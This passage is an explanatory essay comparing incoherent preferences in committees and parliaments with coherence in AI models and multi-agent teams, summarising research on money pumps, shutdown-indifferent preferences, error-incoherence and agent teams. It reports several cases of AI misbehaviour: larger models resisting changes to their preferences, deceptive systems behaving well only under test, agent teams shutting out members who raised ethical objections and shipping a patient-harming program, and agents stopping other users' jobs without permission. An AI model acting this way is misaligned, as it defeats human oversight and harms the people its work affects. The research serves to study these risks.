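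A partial repair can also leave the cycle intact. In one of Grace's examples, a digital assistant agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $2 more for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. Suppose the assistant corrects one valuation and will pay at most $1.50 extra for morning classes. The gym can charge $1.50, and the same steps still waste 50 cents a week. The loss stops only when the assistant will pay no more for morning classes than it would accept to give them up.

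It may not even be clear that inconsistent trades leave a person worse off. Suppose someone values an apple at $1 in some deals and $2 in others. They would sell two apples for $2, spend the money on one apple, and consider each exchange fair. AI Impacts notes that they could then conclude that the whole series was fine. To see a mistake, they would also have to care about having more apples and put that preference ahead of their inconsistent prices.

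Finally, an institution often has to repair itself through the procedure that caused the trouble. If the three committee members vote on which project to make permanent, their preferences among A, B and C are the same as before, so their votes form the same cycle. In the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, one deputy's veto could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and a deputy could use the veto against reform too. A veto first broke up a session in 1652. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, in a session held under special rules that let a majority decide. By then neighboring powers had taken nearly a third of the country.

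### Which obstacles carry over to AI

The obstacles that come from dividing power among members mostly don't apply to a single AI system. Its developer bears much of the loss from its mistakes, because customers leave. The developer can also retrain it without winning a vote. Training may discourage waste directly, because a system rewarded for finishing tasks earns less if it keeps undoing its own work. Developers also replace their models within months or a few years, while a constitution can last for centuries.

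Exploitation is probably also a greater risk for AI than for institutions. To lead a legislature around a voting cycle, an outsider needs control of its agenda and a series of majorities. But someone who finds a trick that works on one copy of a model can try it on every other copy with almost no extra effort. This gives developers a reason to fix the underlying flaw, but also a reason to block only the trick.

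Inconsistencies in AI systems, like those in institutions, can therefore be easy to patch but hard to detect. A neural network's preferences aren't written down as a statute is, and an inconsistency may show up only when someone compares many of its choices. Developers may also care less about coherence than about getting the behavior they want. AI Impacts suggests that the two coincide to the extent that the developer's own preferences are coherent. But a developer is usually a company, whose sales department and safety team want different kinds of behavior.

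Teams of AI agents that serve different users are more like committees, since each agent or user may bear only part of a loss. An AI system that rewrote itself could struggle to fix its inconsistent preferences, as a committee can, because it would have to use those same preferences to judge each repair.

Grace observes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and make inconsistent choices in the Allais puzzle, for example. She doesn't treat this as strong evidence about AI, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took people ages of biological and cultural evolution to achieve.

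### Gaps in a ranking

Avoiding losses may not require full coherence. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), after checking the theorems usually cited. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet the four conditions that Gustafsson lists, but their theorem has nothing to do with losses. Other theorems concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict a chooser's beliefs, not its preferences. Yudkowsky thought the real support came from the complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

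Thornley concentrates on completeness, one of the four conditions. A gap in a ranking is different from a tie. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if the egg comes with a dollar.

A gap could leave a person open to a money pump. The person trades the egg and the dollar for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against a preference, but the dollar is gone. Thornley's defense is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The person may take the album, but must then keep it. Thornley proves that the policy never requires anyone to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know the offers in advance and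 they can reason backward from the last one. The policy also requires remembering which options were turned down, and in an organized anarchy, the people at today's meeting may not know what last month's meeting rejected.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth pointed out in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that vetoes can protect a group without this kind of memory. A chooser with intransitive preferences ranks its options in a circle, while one with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked. Wentworth assumes that a chooser with no ranking between its current option and an alternative keeps what it has. He argued that, for a finite set of options, any incomplete preferences without cycles match those of some committee whose members must all agree to a change.

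*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, has an example with two members, John and David, who share a pizza.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David would both switch from mushroom to pepperoni. But John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they don't rank anchovy against either of the others. Anchovy can't be tied with both, because then mushroom and pepperoni would tie with each other, but they prefer pepperoni.

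No outsider can money-pump this pair, because a switch passes only if it leaves neither member worse off after any fee. After any series of switches, each member is at least as well off as at the start, so the pair can't end up back at the same topping with less money. The three-member committee lacked this protection because every vote could hurt one member badly.

Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Traders accept only trades that suit them, and markets are hard to exploit, but a market as a whole generally has no utility function. Its response to an offer depends on each trader's wealth, and traders don't spontaneously give their wealth away.

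However, a veto protects members only from changes they can refuse. Foreign powers bribed Polish deputies to use their vetoes, which helped keep Poland too weak to defend itself.

### Closing the gaps by agreement

Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that a body like this has a reason to change, because its members can gain by making a contract. Soares recounts their argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

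Suppose a coin toss decides whether John and David start with mushroom or anchovy pizza. If they get mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they get anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. John would veto the anchovy offer, and David would veto the pepperoni offer. Before the toss, however, John could promise to accept anchovy if David promises to accept pepperoni.

| | Equally likely results | David's expected value | John's expected value |
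|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| With the agreement | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

Anchovy is as likely as before, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both gain. They now act on a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If they had a 3 in 4 chance of starting with anchovy, the same agreement would leave David 0.25 worse off. But they could draw lots in advance so that his promise had only a 1 in 3 chance of binding him, and then each would gain 0.25.

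Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members with vetoes have an incentive to keep making such contracts until together they act like a single utility maximizer. Coalition governments do something similar when the parties agree on a joint program before taking office.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weak points in their argument. Members with different beliefs about future offers may not find terms that suit them all. Their valuations may change as they learn more or run out of time, and they may fail to agree on how to share the gain. In the simplest version, the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

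The contract also has to bind them. If the coin gives them mushroom, John does better by breaking his promise, and his veto lets him do so. Parliaments have the same problem, because they usually can't stop their successors from repealing a law. An AI system might be able to bind itself more firmly by changing its own code.

Closing a gap may sometimes be a mistake. Before having children, a person may have no preference among the children they could have. Afterward, they would refuse to exchange their child for another, even for a large reward. The contract argument implies that they should perhaps have promised in advance to accept the exchange, but few parents would find this convincing.

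The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley has proposed deliberately giving AI systems gaps in their preferences. A system with no preference between earlier and later shutdown might not use any resources to prevent shutdown. With his policy, such a system could avoid exploitation without closing the gap. Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests that the system might still close the gap because it would benefit from doing so, which would remove the protection.

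### Power and coherence in AI

An institution can be powerful without being coherent. The US government has no single ranking of ways to save lives, yet it taxes, regulates and fights wars on an enormous scale. Evidence that an AI system is incoherent therefore doesn't show that it is harmless, especially if it is a pseudo-agent that pushes steadily toward one outcome. But an institution's power comes partly from people who pursue fairly consistent aims in their own jobs, and partly from laws that others obey, so the example doesn't show how much an AI system could do if its parts were as inconsistent as the whole.

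The record of institutions also doesn't show that AI will stay incoherent. Much of the inconsistency in institutions persists because losses are shared and members must agree on a repair, and a developer working on a single model can often avoid both problems. AI still may not become coherent, because inconsistencies may be hard to find and developers can block damaging exploits one at a time without removing the underlying inconsistency. AI Impacts allows that the pressure toward coherence may often be too weak to matter. Finding out how coherent AI systems are becoming requires measuring the systems themselves.

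## Whether measured incoherence in AI models and AI teams lowers the risk

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to measure coherence by asking scientists to judge it. He argued that the usual fear about superintelligent AI assumes a machine much more coherent than any person or institution. He suspected that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess".

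Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person both helped make the list and ranked it, but nobody ranked both traits. For coherence, Sohl-Dickstein asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess that undermines itself. He didn't tell the volunteers what he expected to find.

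In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, higher rankings for intelligence went with lower rankings for coherence among living creatures, among AI models and among organizations. He concluded that building advanced AI is unlikely to result in a superhuman pursuit of the wrong goal, though he called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

The volunteers mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. A company with a hundred unrelated products is hard to describe with one utility function, but its products may not interfere with each other. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution has a simple goal but undermines it. Sohl-Dickstein added that people may find a more intelligent creature's behavior harder to understand, so a crow could look less coherent than a sea anemone without being so.

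The choice of organizations could also have created the negative relation between intelligence and coherence. Suppose half of all organizations are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two traits are unrelated. If people have heard only of organizations with at least one of these traits, a list from memory leaves out the quarter that have neither. Half of the intelligent organizations on the list are then coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones are. Sohl-Dickstein asked volunteers for diverse institutions, but they could list only those they knew. The objection is weaker for animals, which don't become well known by being coherent. Even if the rankings are right, Gwern's reply about people and amoebas still applies, because incoherent creatures can be very dangerous to weaker ones.

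### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with a team that measured models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern. Coherence in this sense means agreement across repeated tries, not a consistent ranking of outcomes.

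Suppose a model writes the same program ten times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. The target is always 1.

| Versions that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass, so it rises sharply when a model goes from nearly always failing the test to nearly always passing it.

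Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals.

On all of these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this. But when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more error-incoherent, although about equally accurate. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. However, averaging can't undo an irreversible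 action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less error-incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, with a noisy trend. The researchers also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

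Hägele and colleagues took the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't consider such a system safe. They also make an exception for cases where developers train a model toward the wrong objective. As the model improves, its other errors shrink, and the wrong objective accounts for most of the remaining error. Similarly, if a company pays telephone operators by the number of calls they handle, more skillful operators would get rid of difficult callers more reliably.

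The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and their findings about reasoning length and model size may not hold for the much more capable models released since.

### What a share of error leaves out

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that error-incoherence reveals little about danger. Its author imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, and its incoherence doesn't show whether it would work against people's interests. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as highly coherent. The author also interprets the paper's results on model size differently, and thinks that larger models were either more coherent or no different in most of the experiments.

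The authors replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and that parts of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. They wrote that a more precise name for what they had measured would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. Their revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

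Consistency within a single attempt matters a great deal for long campaigns. Suppose an AI system manages a budget that its owners want to keep unchanged. At the start of each attempt it picks growth or cuts at random, then moves the budget by 0.5 in that direction in each of 120 rounds. Over many attempts the average change is zero, so its error-incoherence is 100 percent, even though every attempt moves the budget by 60 units.

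One commenter on the LessWrong post defended part of the paper's argument. A very capable system with the wrong goal would know how to reach that goal and do so each time, the commenter argued, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against such a system. The post's author replied that a deceptive system would behave well during tests, so testers would see only its random mistakes. The commenter's argument is therefore more reassuring about models that don't recognize tests or adapt to them. Another commenter noted that randomness can be deliberate. A good poker player, for example, has to bluff unpredictably and would be measured as incoherent.

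### The committee's error-incoherence

The three-member committee with a random agenda shows how much the measure depends on when someone takes it. Its majorities go in a circle over projects, but its budget grows by an average of 1/12 of a unit per round, with a variance of 17/144. Suppose the public wants no change in the budget. After t rounds, the bias is t/12 and the variance is 17t/144, so

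error-incoherence = 17t/(t² + 17t) = 17/(t + 17).

For a committee whose members all have the same preferences, the variance per round is 5/144, and the formula becomes 5/(t + 5).

| Rounds | Circular preferences | Identical members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 83% |
| 17 | 50% | 23% |
| 120 | 12% | 4% |

An auditor who examined the first committee's decisions one at a time would find that 94 percent of its error is random. If the auditor instead compared budgets 120 rounds apart, they would find that 88 percent of the error is systematic, even though the committee behaves the same way throughout.

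The last column also shows that error-incoherence is a poor test of whether a body has consistent preferences. The identical members agree about everything, but their committee's error-incoherence is still 83 percent after one round because a die roll determines which proposals they vote on.

Measured incoherence depends just as much on the choice of target. If the public wanted the budget to grow by 1/12 of a unit per round, the committee would have no bias, and its error-incoherence would be 100 percent over any number of rounds. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with correct answers to avoid this difficulty. People often disagree about what a ministry is for, so they would also disagree about how much of its error is systematic.

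The committee's error-incoherence falls over time because its rounds are independent, so its random movements partly cancel while its lean keeps adding up. The AI models' error-incoherence rose with the length of their work. The steps of a model's reasoning depend on one another, and one wrong assumption near the start can change the rest of the attempt. An AI system that answers millions of separate questions, with a slight lean toward its developer's products in each answer, would be more like the committee. Its individual answers might seem erratic, but their total effect on sales would be quite predictable.

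### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a more intelligent system could be less coherent and still more effective. He proposed that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction that the system applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently would have an effective capability of 50. A successor with a capability of 300 that applies only 30 percent coherently would have an effective capability of 90. The successor's coherence would have to fall to about 17 percent to cancel its gain in capability.

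A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought that Google was more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable now. Another suggested that a system strong enough to absorb the losses from incoherence may have better uses for its effort than becoming coherent. Developers also have a reason to favor intelligence multiplied by coherence over intelligence alone, since customers pay for finished work.

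The multiplication treats coherence as a single number, which is often misleading. The committee is completely consistent about plain changes to its budget, but its preferences among projects are circular, so an average would not describe its behavior on either. The formula also suits cumulative damage better than plans in which every step must succeed. Sohl-Dickstein himself recommended measuring effective capability by experiment.

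### Consistent preferences in larger models

There is also evidence that coherence rises with capability. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, to allow for models that favor whichever option comes first, and used the choices to fit a utility to each outcome.

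In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for random choices. A single set of utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and larger models' ratings of gambles were closer to expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

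Consistent preferences can themselves be alarming. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were less willing to accept major changes to their preferences, but more averse to gaining power by coercion.

These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. To fit utilities, Mazeika and colleagues combined a model's repeated answers, so a model that chose one outcome 60 percent of the time counted as preferring it. Combining answers removes much of the variation between them and leaves the model's overall preference, while error-incoherence measures how large that variation is. A model can therefore have consistent preferences across thousands of questions and still be hard to predict on any one of them.

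Critics of this research mostly question whether such preferences guide behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. But it reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

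Other work finds less consistency. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a comparison of stated and revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether the numbers that models assign to a person's preferences could come from one stable utility measured in dollars, and found that they could not.

The consistency of AI models' stated choices is good evidence that they can represent a ranking of outcomes, but weaker evidence that they will act on it. Institutions have similar gaps between words and actions. A ministry can publish the same clear mission statement every year and spend its money on something else. The risk to outsiders depends more on how the ministry spends its money than on its mission statement, and more on a model's actions than on its stated choices.

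### Teams that share a goal

Developers now often have several AI agents work together, and such a team is a collective decision body even if every agent runs on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, with each team using a single Claude model.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals in the final test, because 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would have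 cost an average of $1,445 per patient. In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. The table gives the team's average safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Claude model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
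| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

These are differences between averages, usually over about 30 runs, so they show more than extra scatter. The teams tended toward the less safe result, even though their members had the same goals and underlying model as the agent that worked alone. The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had both the largest and the smallest gap, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on the other.

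Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the lean to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on that task, though they explained the recommender's results less clearly. Each programmer dealt sensibly with its own part of the problem, as departments do in Cyert and March's account of the firm.

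Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program, and it brought most teams close to the single agent's level.

An earlier experiment suggests that a team's bias can persist despite objections from its own members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams the same kinds of software task and ten consulting requests based on US enforcement actions, such as one from a bank that wanted higher profits. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 served the client's business goals better than single agents but scored lower on ethics. Single agents refused more requests, but about 78 percent of the ethics gap remained when Shen and colleagues excluded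 refusals.

When some agents refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. This comes close to optimization pressure, because the team continued its task despite objections that would have stopped a single agent. It shows that a group can pursue a common goal without acting on its members' scruples. However, the teams had a shared assignment, so they weren't incoherent in the way the three-member committee is.

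The effect depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consulting and on the sepsis task but stayed the same size for the recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested. Srinivasan and colleagues found large sepsis gaps in later Claude models, which suggests that the improvement may not have lasted, although the two experiments used different team structures.

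### Teams that serve different people

Agents that work for different users are more like legislators with separate constituencies. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for something scarce. It compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served all the users.

| Setting and measure | Model | Team | Coordinator |
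|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software release queue, share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic with information spread over several calls, patients scheduled successfully | Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 45% | 60% |

The agents in these teams could send each other messages. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

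Larger teams often failed because most members did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a team under pressure to perform might come to reward members for overriding each other.

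These results partly support the skeptic, since a team that wastes most of a shared budget would also waste much of the effort it put into a harmful plan. But the waste also hurts people, as in the clinic, where many urgent patients didn't get an appointment before their deadline even though every agent was trying to help its own patient.

Agents can also fail together because they are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. Adding a warning that others might follow a routing tip made them crowd onto one road, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. A little variety can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running a model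 called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs out of eight when each received a different number, compared with 5.12 when they all received the same number. Removing inconsistency between members can make a group less capable.

The teams' failures were often easy to repair. In the clinic, extra instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent success across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84 percent. One such instruction was not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment. In the contest over computing, a team lead told to put the most valuable work first lifted teams of four and eight above the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a lead may not be available when agents from different owners meet by chance.

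Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, reports an even larger effect from rules. Han divided 16 clues to a puzzle among several small language models, checked what each one reported, and collected the valid clues in a shared table. Under these rules, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter model without them by 58 percentage points, using the same number of calls. The arrangement worked only if enough of the decisive clues reached the table. Accuracy was 26 percent when the table held about 36 percent of them on average, and 96 percent when it held 76 percent. A change in how agents share information can therefore suddenly make a team much more capable, and tests of the individual models would not reveal it.
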